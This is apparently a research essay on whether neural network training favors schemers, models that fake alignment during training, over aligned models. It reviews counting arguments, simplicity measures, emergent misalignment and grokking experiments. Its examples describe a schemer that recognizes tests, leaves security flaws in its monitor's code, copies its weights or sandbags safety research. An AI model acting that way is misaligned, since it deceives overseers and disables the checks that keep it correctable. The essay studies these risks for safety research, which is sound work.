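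The same thing happens in large networks when a computation uses only some of the weights. The rest can vary freely, so many settings compute the same function. Volume is therefore related to what Carlsmith calls "parameter simplicity", the number of parameters a network uses to encode its algorithm. He leaves open how to measure that number.

The volume of f is the probability of getting f from random weights. Gradient descent could in principle find functions at quite different rates, so the claim that training favors functions with large volumes could be false. This distinguishes volume from trivial simplicity, though the two may look alike because volume is a probability.

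### The counting argument for schemers

Carlsmith describes a "strict counting argument" for expecting schemers. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to score well, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, which says that because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, we should assign substantial probability to getting one unless we have some reason to think training avoids it.

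We need to know how likely each possible goal is before we can turn the number of goals into a probability, so the counting argument is a claim about total volume. Suppose there are a million possible schemer goals and one aligned goal. If each schemer has a thousandth of the aligned model's volume, the schemers as a group are a thousand times as likely as the aligned model, but if each has a billionth, the aligned model is a thousand times as likely as all the schemers combined. The schemers are more likely as a group only if each is less than about 20 bits more complex than the aligned model.

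### The overfitting objection

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning falsely predicts that training will nearly always produce networks that overfit. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new data, so there are many more ways to overfit.

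Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such addition problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network trained on just 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, and almost all of these are wrong nearly everywhere else. Yet the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. Larger networks can compute even more of these bad functions, but they usually generalize better than smaller ones.

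Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can compute functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were usually quite close to those that ordinary training finds.

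Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Schemers get 50% if the outcomes are "schemer" and "not a schemer", but nearly all the probability if every possible goal is a separate outcome. Belrose and Pope think this undermines the looser argument too, because counting "lots of ways" also depends on how someone chose to divide the outcomes.

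They add that networks are biased toward functions with low sensitivity, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. This point is weaker because such a bias hardly penalizes rare exceptions.

### Counting weight settings instead

Defenders of the counting argument reply that it should count settings of the weights, and that the false prediction about overfitting comes from counting functions instead.

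Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each either 0 or 1, and a general rule for addition needs 100 of them to have specific values. The other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 settings compute the rule. Suppose also that memorizing the training answers needs 300 weights to have specific values, and the other 700 determine the answers to all the other problems. There could then be 2^700 functions that memorize, but the addition rule still has 2^200 times as many settings as all of them combined.

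This reply works, but it also removes the counting argument's apparent support for schemers. Suppose that being a schemer of any kind requires 140 weights to have specific values, and the other weights determine its long-term goal. If the aligned model requires only 100 specific values, it has 2^40 times the volume of all the schemers combined. The variety of schemer goals doesn't add to the schemers' volume, because the count of free weights already includes it. If the two numbers were swapped, the schemers would together have 2^40 times the volume of the aligned model.

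The overfitting objection defeats the version of the argument that counts goals or functions. A count of weight settings might still favor schemers, but no one has done one. It would require working out which weights a goal depends on, and a network may not have one definite goal.

### The coding bound

A theorem from information theory connects volume to description length:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1))

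Here K(f) is the description length of f, and O(1) is a constant that depends on the network's design and on how its weights are drawn, but not on f. The bound holds because a program containing a description of the network can compute the volume of every function and give each one a label, with shorter labels for larger volumes. A function with volume P(f) gets a label of about −log₂ P(f) bits. The label and the program together describe f, so K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) plus a constant, which rearranges to the bound.

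A function with a large volume must therefore have a short description. A short description doesn't guarantee a large volume, though. For example, parity has a very short description, but transformers with random weights almost never compute it on long inputs. The constant in the bound can also be large. If it is 10,000 bits, the bound is above 1 for any function with a description shorter than that, so it doesn't restrict the function's probability.

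In a footnote, Carlsmith worries that the theorem is nearly trivial. It seems to apply to any distribution over weights, and its code is built from that same distribution. "Simpler functions are more likely" would then mean little more than "more likely functions get shorter labels". He says he hasn't investigated the result and notes that Chris Mingard, who studies these volumes, considers it non-trivial.

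The worry seems right about the bound alone. A distribution that nearly always produced some bizarre function would also satisfy it if the constant were large enough to cover that function's description. Whether real networks favor simple functions depends on how large the constant is and how close volumes come to the bound, and researchers have to measure both. Carlsmith finds such measurements more interesting than the theorem because they use a definition of complexity that doesn't come from the weights.

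### Volumes in small networks

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) took such measurements for functions that take seven bits and return yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 answers, and there are about 3 × 10^38 functions. The researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured each function's complexity by how much Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method, could shorten its string of answers.

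Volume fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, but the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In ordinary networks the two effects nearly cancelled, so a random draw was about as likely to land at one level of complexity as at another. For example, a function that is ten bits more complex is about a thousand times less likely to be drawn, but there are about a thousand times as many functions at that level.

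Mingard and colleagues also tested how strong the bias has to be. They weakened some networks' preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 answers and tested them on the rest. When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse. Even these networks made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were too many complex functions for that to be enough. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. So the second premise of the simplicity argument, that training prefers simpler models, can be true but predict very little if the preference is too weak.

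These experiments also support the link between volume and training. Mingard and colleagues combined the volumes from random weights with how well functions of each complexity fitted the data, and the result matched the main trends in the functions gradient descent found. They saw similar patterns on two standard image datasets, where the networks were too large for the full calculation. None of these experiments involved anything like a goal, and a string of 128 answers is a very small function.

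### Volumes in trained language models

Random sampling doesn't work for a language model, because no draw would hit the right function. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights instead. They move away in many random directions, record how far they can go before the model's predictions change by a set amount, and use these distances to estimate the volume of the region where predictions stay within that limit. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance that a random draw of weights lands in this region at about one in 10^360,000,000, which is a complexity of about 1.2 billion bits.

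They also compared a normal image network with a poisoned one. By the end of training, the poisoned network's region was smaller. This fits the reply to Belrose and Pope's objection: there are enormous numbers of networks that overfit, but each occupies less space. The difference appeared even when Scherlis and Belrose measured it on training images, where the two networks behaved the same. They hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behavior.

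Carlsmith thinks a simpler goal could save about 50 bits at most. Detecting that difference in an estimate of 1.2 billion bits would require accuracy to about one part in 24 million. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. Their method also measures only the region around one set of weights, but distant settings may compute the same function.

It is also uncertain whether training follows volume in networks of this size. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample weights exactly in proportion to their starting probability and fit to the data. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which the chance of ending up in a whole low-error region is proportional to that region's volume. Their results are consistent with this weaker version but don't establish it.

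### The smallest weights that do the job

Developers often shrink all of a network's weights slightly at every training step, a technique called weight decay. This favors solutions with a small norm. In the model with two weights that must add up to 2, gradient descent can stop at (2, 0), but weight decay would then pull the weights towards (1, 1).

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for some networks the smallest possible norm depends almost entirely on description length. The networks are "looped", meaning that they apply the same layers repeatedly for as long as they need, and their weights can take only a fixed set of evenly spaced values. If we add up the sizes of the weights, in units of the smallest nonzero value, the smallest total that can compute a function f is

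minimum total weight ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Other common norms give the same result once we raise them to the appropriate power.

The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in where the nonzero weights are. If a network has k of them, specifying the position of each takes about log₂ k bits, so together they can store about k log₂ k bits. Musat showed how to build a network that uses its weights this efficiently, and that no network can do much better. This also ties parameter simplicity to description length, since the most efficient network has few nonzero weights, nearly all as small as possible.

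The theorem fixes the leading constant at 1 but not the smaller terms, which matter a great deal when comparing goals. For a program of K = 1,000,000 bits, K / log₂ K gives about 50,000 weights, while solving k log₂ k = K for k gives about 63,000. Both formulas are valid versions of the theorem for very large programs, but at this size they differ by 13,000 weights, whereas a goal that is 60 bits shorter would save only three or four weights.

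The theorem also covers only the smallest solution that exists, and Musat doesn't analyze whether gradient descent finds it. Ordinary transformers aren't looped, although a model that writes out a chain of thought is similar because it runs the same network again for each token. Since the theorem ignores running time, whatever description length implies about schemers also applies under the theorem.

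Small norm and large volume are different properties, at least in these looped networks. Musat considered drawing every weight independently at random. As the networks get wider, either the draws almost never produce a small norm, or they almost always produce a network that never outputs anything. A preference for small weights may therefore come close to a preference for short programs even where drawing weights at random does not favor them.

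### A narrow lesson and a broad one

Researchers have compared weight-based measures directly in a case of emergent misalignment, where training a language model further on harmful examples from one narrow area can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by learning to behave badly in general. In a pre-registered survey, experts failed to predict that models would learn to behave badly in general.

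In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used this case to study inductive bias. In their early experiments, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time.

Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine was hard. The researchers tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but general misalignment still appeared even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With fewer bad examples, the model didn't learn either the narrow behavior or the general one well. They succeeded by penalizing changes in the model's behavior outside medicine, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The resulting models gave bad medical advice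 up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

The researchers then compared the two solutions at different sizes. Scaling them was easy because the researchers had kept the original model fixed and trained only a small addition to it, in some cases a single vector. The general solution reached a lower error on the medical examples, typically with a smaller norm. The narrow solution had a higher error even at its best size. When the researchers mixed random noise into the additions, the narrow solution's error rose faster at every level of noise. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

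| Measure | Which solution it favors |
|---|---|
| Description length | General, because "only in medicine" takes extra bits |
| Weight norm | General, as measured |
| Parameter volume | General, judging by its tolerance of noise |
| Average sensitivity on the training examples | Neither, because every example is medical |
| Speed cost | Neither by much, because recognizing a medical question is quick |
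| Smallest change in the model's behavior | Narrow |

The last row shows how much the choice of measure matters. The general solution changed the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one, so anyone who expected training to change behavior as little as possible would have predicted the narrow solution. Training instead found the general solution, which was smaller in terms of weights. The noise test is only indirect evidence about volume, because it explored the space of small additions and not the whole network. The predictions in the table are also easier to make now that the result is known.

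The simplicity argument concerns models that score equally well, but the general solution fitted the medical examples better than the narrow one, so gradient descent may have selected it just for its lower error. The narrow model may have fitted worse because it has to recognize each question as medical, and the standard measure of error heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a general model always gives the "correct" bad answer a probability of 90%. Its average error is about 0.11. If a narrow model gives that answer 95% on most questions but only 1% on the one question in 20 that it fails to recognize, its average error is about 0.28. Selection for lower error would be a case of Carlsmith's first account, in which simplicity matters because it improves the score. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers some support for a link with training error, reporting that none of the 29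 learning schedules tried on one model matched or lowered the error while leaving the model better aligned in general.

### How general the general solution is

Later work suggests that "bad in general" overstates what these models learn. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal representations to measure how close 822 test questions were to the harmful training examples. The models behaved worse on questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

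Li and colleagues also found that changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. Soligo and colleagues had reported that models trained on different harmful datasets end up with the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets that share an advice or chat format, but found almost no similarity between the directions learned from bad medical advice and from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its misalignment worse.

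*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle in another way. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

The models still misbehaved well outside the subject of their training, so these results don't show that training favors the narrow solution. But they do suggest that the broad lesson depends on which questions the original model already treats as similar. A condition such as "only in medicine" adds a lot of complexity if the model represents medical and financial advice in much the same way, while one that separates advice from code may add much less. This could help explain why some models are misaligned only when coding comes up.

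It seems reasonable to infer that weight-based measures penalize exceptions and favor one general disposition, which may be good or bad, although none of these experiments compared an aligned model with a schemer. If so, harmful examples tend to produce broadly harmful models, and good examples should tend to produce broadly good ones rather than trigger programs, which need extra weights for their exception. We can infer much less about schemers. A schemer's weights don't have to contain an exception, because a single long-term goal leads it to behave well in training and badly later.

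## Why training outputs cannot separate aligned models from schemers

A schemer that pretends to be aligned throughout training produces the same training outputs as the aligned model. Any complexity measure based only on those outputs therefore gives both models the same score. A simplicity argument that favors one of them must rely on something else, such as what the models would do on other inputs, how they work internally, or which weights they use.

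### The proof

Suppose the training inputs are x₁, x₂, …, xₘ, and write T(f) for the table of outputs that a model f gives on them:

T(f) = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₘ))

Let T(f) be the table that lists model f's output on each training input. A complexity measure based on training outputs is a rule C that assigns a number to each such table. If two models f and g give the same output on every training input, then T(f) and T(g) are the same table, so C(T(f)) = C(T(g)) for any choice of C.

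If an aligned model and a schemer give the same outputs on every training input, any measure that depends only on those outputs scores them equally. This applies to reward, error, the opinion of anyone who reads the outputs, and every complexity measure computed from the outputs alone. If the models' answers vary at random, having the same outputs means giving each possible answer the same probability. If a measure also uses the chain of thought, the chain counts as an output, and the schemer has to write the same reasoning as the aligned model to get the same score.

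More data of the same kind doesn't help, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data, and here that ratio is 1. If a particular schemer started out a third as likely as the aligned model, it is still a third as likely after a billion examples on which they agree.

### A compression score for three models

Lempel-Ziv compression, which Mingard and colleagues used on small networks, is one such measure. One version reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each as short as possible without repeating an earlier one. A string that yields fewer pieces counts as simpler.

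In an invented example, a model reviews 15 programs, each with a security flaw. It outputs 1 if it reports the flaw and 0 if it says nothing. Only the first ten appear in training. The last two belong to the system that monitors the model, and the schemer works out that leaving their flaws in place will help it later. The trigger program checks for a file name that only those two contain and outputs 0 if it finds it.

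| Model | Outputs in training | Pieces | Outputs on all 15 programs | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 1111111111 | 4 | 111111111111111 | 5 |
| Schemer | 1111111111 | 4 | 111111111111100 | 6 |
| Trigger program | 1111111111 | 4 | 111111111111100 | 6 |

In training, every model's string splits into 1, 11, 111 and 1111. On the full table, the aligned model's string has one more piece, 11111, while the other two strings have two more, 1110 and 0. The full table separates the aligned model from the other two, but only by including outputs that do not occur in training. It still doesn't separate the schemer from the trigger program, because they misbehave on the same inputs, though for different reasons.

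Developers can enlarge the training table through adversarial training, searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and then training on them. If they add the 14th program, the trigger program outputs 0 and loses reward, so training changes it. The schemer also loses reward if it mistakes the test for a real opportunity. If it recognizes the test, it outputs 1, and the tie now covers eleven programs instead of ten. The proof still applies to the larger table.

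Adversarial training can still remove trigger programs whose signals testers can produce, as well as schemers that are bad at spotting tests. If a test is identical to a real opportunity, a schemer with no other information can't behave well in one and badly in the other. But adversarial training can't remove a model that misbehaves only on inputs the testers can't reproduce.

### Different motives with the same reward

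Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar tie in systems closer to current ones. In their behavioral selection model, an AI's behavior results from many computations inside it, called "cognitive patterns". Training strengthens or weakens these patterns according to the behavior they cause. A pattern is fit if the actions it favors give it influence over the AI's behavior after deployment.

Mallen and Shlegeris estimate fitness by drawing a graph of causes and effects. In their main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that grades the agent's work. If a pattern leads to high reward, it gains influence in deployment. That influence can lead to long-term power, which can lead to an outcome such as a world full of paperclips.

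In this graph, the reward-seeker pursues a cause of influence, while the schemer pursues an effect of it. A patchwork, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a "kludge", combines narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, in the proportions that earn the most reward. All three can produce the same highest-scoring behavior, and in this simple model they are maximally fit.

Patchworks have some experimental support. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that cares about cheating when it writes code but behaves well in conversation. They also give a reason to expect more general motives. When training includes a new kind of task, a patchwork may have no motive that fits it, while a reward-seeker already has a reason to do well, so training strengthens the general motive. But if developers use only a few reward functions, one narrow motive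 for each could be enough.

Fitness doesn't distinguish between these motives, so which one training produces depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "implicit prior". This includes everything that affects the outcome apart from selection on behavior, such as what the model learned from predicting text, how many parameters a motive takes up, how many different goals would lead to scheming, and any preference for speed that doesn't work through reward. They compare the process to Bayesian inference, with fitness as the evidence. On this view, we should think of an AI's motives as a draw from the resulting probability distribution rather than assume that the fittest motive always wins.

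The tie is only approximate in practice. A schemer might give up some reward to copy its weights to another computer or to do deliberately poor safety research, and it might get caught. Developers also look at more than reward before they deploy a model. For example, tests that offer a high reward for doing something harmful may remove reward-seekers and leave the most capable schemers. Mallen has since stressed that the theoretical model also leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, and that this might be the main influence on them.

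### What could break the tie

Models with identical training outputs can still differ in several ways.

- They can give different outputs on other inputs. Average sensitivity over all possible inputs takes these into account, as does a compression score for the full table.
- They can run different algorithms. Hubinger's comparison of description lengths depends on this, and so do speed arguments.
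- They can have different weights, even if they compute the same function everywhere. A tiny network that computes w₁ × w₂ × x multiplies its input by 4 if its weights are 2 and 2, and also if they are 4 and 1. The squares of the weights add up to 8 for the pair (2, 2) and 17 for the pair (4, 1), so weight decay favors (2, 2).

Gradient descent updates a model's weights, and the size of each update depends on both the error and how strongly the weight affects the output. The proof therefore shows only that training outputs can't be the reason training favors an aligned model over a schemer, or the reverse. Training could still favor one of them for other reasons.

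### Whether a network has one definite algorithm

Belrose and Pope's objection about overfitting applies to arguments that count functions. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger said he had never meant to count functions. He thinks a valid count has to be over algorithms, and he usually thinks of the counting argument in terms of infinite strings of random bits that a universal computer reads as programs. One in 1,024 of these strings begins with a given 10-bit program, and one in 2,048 begins with a given 11-bit program, so counting strings leads to the halving rule. Two programs that compute the same function can get different weights in this count.

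Belrose had understood Hubinger to be counting functions and thought the bit-string version was even worse. It describes an ideal learning method that nobody can run, then assumes the conclusions carry over to gradient descent, which works very differently. Belrose also suspected Hubinger of holding three beliefs, all of which Belrose rejected: that there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network runs, that this algorithm is something like a Turing machine or a circuit, and that we can count such algorithms separately from the network and its function.

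Hubinger agreed that random bit strings are a poor model of deep learning. He would rather use whatever prior is closest to deep learning and still simple enough to reason about. Belrose replied that the neural network Gaussian process fits that description. It describes the functions that extremely wide networks compute when their weights are random. Hubinger liked the suggestion but said that connecting such low-level properties to something like deception is tricky. Belrose had never seen an argument that made this connection and challenged Hubinger to give one.

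This disagreement may matter less than it seems for predicting behavior. A Gaussian process gives probabilities for a network's outputs on new inputs, given its training outputs, without identifying the algorithm that produces them. If it made misbehavior on new inputs likely, developers would have reason to worry whether or not the network had one definite algorithm. Belrose's doubt is a bigger problem for arguments that start from the parts of an algorithm. If there is no fact about where a network's knowledge ends and its goal begins, the goal has no definite length in bits.

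### Same behavior, different probability

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop a theory in which a program's internal structure affects its probability, even among programs that behave identically. They study Turing machines, simple abstract computers that follow a table of instructions. A universal machine can run any Turing machine by looking up that machine's instructions. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread each instruction with some probability. This turns the separate programs into points in a continuous space of slightly unreliable programs, much as a trained network is a point in the space of possible weights.

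Two programs that answer every question correctly fit the data equally well, but small errors in their adjustable numbers may do more damage to one than to the other. As a simplified example, suppose each program has one adjustable number, w, and that program A has an error of w² and program B has an error of w⁴. Both are perfect at w = 0. If we tolerate an error of up to 0.0001, w can be up to 0.01 away from zero for program A and up to 0.1 away, ten times as far, for program B.

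The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast this room shrinks as we tolerate less error. For a small error ε, the room is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so λ is 1/2 for program A and 1/4 for program B. After n examples, the total probability of a perfect program and its slightly faulty neighbors is roughly proportional to

n^(−λ)

If two perfect programs have coefficients of 3 and 5, the neighborhood of the first is about a million times as likely as that of the second after 1,000 examples. This ignores some smaller terms, which Murfet and Troiani think could matter in practice. The result fits the earlier calculation from Bayes' rule, because the odds between the two perfect programs never change, but the data rule out more of the faulty versions around the fragile program, which has the higher coefficient.

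Murfet and Troiani work through the example of a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They consider 30 kinds of misreading and run the machine for two steps on six short strings. For 24 of the 30, a single misreading never changes an answer. They also look at a second machine that computes the same function by different steps, but they compare the two machines on only one kind of misreading, where the results are the same. That comparison therefore doesn't demonstrate a difference in probability, and the claim that structure matters rests on the general theory. One of its results is that if a machine still gives the right answers after any C misreadings among d possible kinds, with everything else held fixed, its coefficient is at most

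d / (2(C + 1))

For the 24 harmless kinds, tolerating one misreading lowers this upper limit from 12 to 6.

An earlier paper, *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021), showed that a program's description length bounds its learning coefficient. Murfet and Troiani point out that a universal machine could have the results of part of a program built in, so that it skips those instructions and misreading them doesn't change the output. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the choice of universal machine, as description length does. The invariance theorem limits how much description length can vary between machines, but no known theorem does this for the learning coefficient.

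The theory doesn't cover schemers, so we can only guess how it would apply to them. Instructions that never affect a training output don't raise the learning coefficient, because misreading them doesn't change how well the program fits. These include the instructions a trigger program follows once its signal appears, so the program's neighborhood would also contain programs that respond to the signal differently. A schemer, however, uses its reasoning about training to choose its training outputs, and a mistake in that reasoning could lower its reward. The learning coefficient might therefore count against schemers more than against trigger programs, but this depends on how easily such mistakes would change what the schemer does.

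### When training replaces one circuit with another

Gradient descent only roughly resembles Bayesian inference, so experiments have to show whether training responds to differences that don't appear in a model's answers. The clearest examples of such a response come from grokking, where a network that already gets every training example right later learns to handle new ones.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Two kinds of circuit, or internal mechanism, can get every training sum right. One memorizes the answers and the other follows a general method. Networks learn the memorizing circuit faster, so at first they fail on new sums. Much later, they come to rely on the general circuit and get new sums right.

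Varma and colleagues explain this by efficiency, meaning how confidently a circuit can answer at a given weight norm. With weight decay, training gradually shifts weight to the more efficient circuit. Memorizing more sums takes a larger norm, but the general circuit handles new sums without changing. So there should be a critical number of training sums above which the general circuit is more efficient and below which the memorizing circuit is.

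"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" describes a test in which networks that had learned from all 12,769 possible sums were trained further on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to almost zero. The networks already had every sum in the subset right, so there were no wrong answers for training to correct. Training still replaced a circuit that worked on all the sums with one that worked only on the subset. The final accuracy was the same whether weight decay was strong or weak, as the theory predicted.

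With slightly more training sums than the estimated critical number, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with intermediate accuracy on new sums. Varma and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of the two circuits. Such a mixture supports Belrose's doubt that every network runs one definite algorithm.

The circuits in these experiments give the same answers but differ in the quantity that training minimizes, which also depends on confidence and weight norm. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proved that when the learning rate and weight decay are both extremely small, a network that fits its training data perfectly moves along the set of perfect fits in whichever direction shrinks its weights fastest. In the model with two weights that must add up to 2, the error becomes very low within about ten steps, but the weights take a few hundred steps to get close to (1, 1), where the model adds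 any two numbers correctly.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) connects grokking to the learning coefficient. In the simple networks it studies, each hidden unit that a solution needs typically adds (3p − 1)/2 to the solution's coefficient, where p is the modulus. If p is 97, that is 145 per unit, so solutions that need fewer distinct units are heavily favored. The paper describes grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a general one with a lower coefficient. But the coefficient only determines which solution is more probable in the Bayesian sense. Whether and when gradient descent reaches that solution depends on the details of training.

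Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without it, usually more slowly, and they suspect that gradient descent has another bias with a similar effect. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports networks that generalized without weight decay while their weights grew, and concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential. But each of these networks was trained to match the output probabilities of another network that had already learned to add with a different modulus. Those probabilities carry extra information, so a network could not fit them just by memorizing the right answers. Without such a teacher, networks trained on 30% of the sums generalized with weight decay, but those trained without it had not generalized after 15,000 steps.

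Other details of training can determine which circuit a network ends up using. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that networks trained on 20% of the sums modulo 127 found a general solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but not at 0.005. The general solution may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grokked and then, much later, became substantially less accurate on new examples. Weight decay reduced this drop in one type of network.

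None of these experiments involved goals, and Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning. But if their explanation also applies to models with goals, training could keep changing a model's motives after its behavior is perfect. More varied training might also make training less likely to select patchworks, which resemble the memorizing circuit because each new kind of task may need another motive. That variety wouldn't separate an aligned model from a schemer in the same way, since each can handle a new task with the goal it already has. Which of them is more efficient would depend on how much weight norm each needs for its goal and for the reasoning that turns that goal into good behavior.

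## Measuring the complexity of a goal apart from capabilities

To compare an aligned model with a schemer, we need to know how much each model's goal adds to the knowledge and skills that both need anyway. That quantity is goal complexity:

goal complexity = K(goal | world model and skills)

The vertical bar means "given", so the program that specifies the goal can use the model's existing knowledge and capabilities. A program that had to define chess from scratch would be fairly long, but one that could use the model's knowledge of chess might need only the instruction "win at chess".

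A model's total description length is then roughly

K(model) ≈ K(world model and skills) + K(goal | world model and skills)

Hubinger treats the first term as the same for every candidate he compares, so they differ only in goal complexity. This is plausible when training is highly varied, because even a schemer must know what honesty is to fake it. Carlsmith also takes this view and credits it to *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

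The first term doesn't always cancel for proxy models. If the coin never moves during training, an agent that just goes right doesn't need a concept of a coin, so both its knowledge and its goal can be simpler.

### Pointing to a concept

If a model already has a concept, a pointer to it amounts to the instruction "go for that". It isn't obvious why this pointer should take more bits for a complex concept than for a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi probably takes more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, the pointers to them seem equally short.

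If a model stored its concepts in order of complexity, as in a numbered database, simpler concepts would tend to have shorter pointers, but the pointers could differ far less than the concepts do. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure takes 23 parameters and is number 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and is number 125,355. Those numbers take 4 and 17 bits to write in binary, so a difference of almost 10,000 parameters between the concepts becomes a difference of 13 bits between the pointers. A network also might not order its concepts by complexity. If it ordered them by how often training used them, honesty could come before hydrogen even if honesty is the more complex concept.

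The schemer may still have an advantage, because it can use whichever long-term goal has the shortest pointer. Suppose the intended goal is number 12,634 in the database, reward is number 35,364, and at least one goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. The pointers then take 14 bits, 16 bits and at most 7 bits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to argue from simplicity to scheming if we only compare finished models, though he doubts we should rely much on pointers or databases.

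The picture also assumes that the intended goal is a single concept. In his comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Kirk imagines a goal as a weighted combination of concepts. "Be helpful, harmless and honest" might then need three pointers and weights to balance them.

A more basic assumption is that the model stores concepts at all. The shortest program that does well in training might contain little more than the laws of physics and work out everything else while running. It would have no stored concept of honesty for its goal to refer to, so an aligned version might have to define honesty within the goal. Real language models seem quite different, since they learn a huge number of human concepts from text.

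### Two upper limits

Carlsmith estimates how much a simpler goal could save in two ways. He first ignores pointers and asks how many parameters a concept such as honesty could take up. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this kind and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The average is then at most

10,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters

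If the simplest schemer's goal took just one parameter, the schemer would save 999,999 parameters by leaving honesty out of its goal, or about a millionth of the network. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative. It also overstates the saving, because the schemer still has to represent honesty somewhere.

His other estimate covers only the pointer. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts (about a million billion) that could serve as goals. Giving each concept its own 50-bit number is enough to tell them apart, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the aligned model's pointer is about average and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer's pointer is at most about 50 parameters shorter.

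The saving could be much smaller than the limit. If every concept has a 50-bit number, all the pointers are equally long and the schemer saves nothing. We could instead give one schemer's goal the one-bit pointer 0 and put a 1 in front of every other concept's number, which makes those pointers 51 bits long. That schemer then saves the full 50 bits. Both codes are reasonably efficient on average, so we can't tell from the limit alone whether the saving is closer to 0 or 50 bits.

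### What 50 bits are worth

Carlsmith concludes that the saving is tiny, because 50 parameters are one twenty-billionth of the network. But under the halving rule, a 50-bit saving makes the schemer about 10^15 times as likely as the aligned model.

| Saving, at one bit per parameter | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds under the halving rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bits | 7 in a trillion | 128 to 1 |
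| 50 bits | 1 in 20 billion | About 10^15 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 1 in a million | About 10^301,030 to 1 |

Which column matters depends on how training selects. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters that the network can use to earn more reward, the share of the network is the better measure. Fifty extra parameters in a trillion would hardly change the reward, and the randomness of training would probably hide the difference. If training is instead more like drawing programs at random and keeping one that fits, the odds are the better measure, and the size of the rest of the network doesn't matter.

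There are also possibilities in between. Suppose that

odds = 2^(s × bits saved)

where s is the strength of the preference for short goals. The halving rule sets s to 1. If s is 0.1, a 50-bit saving makes the schemer 32 times as likely, and if s is 0.01, only 1.4 times. Mingard and colleagues' random draws of small networks fit a value near 1, but those networks computed functions of seven bits and had nothing like a goal.

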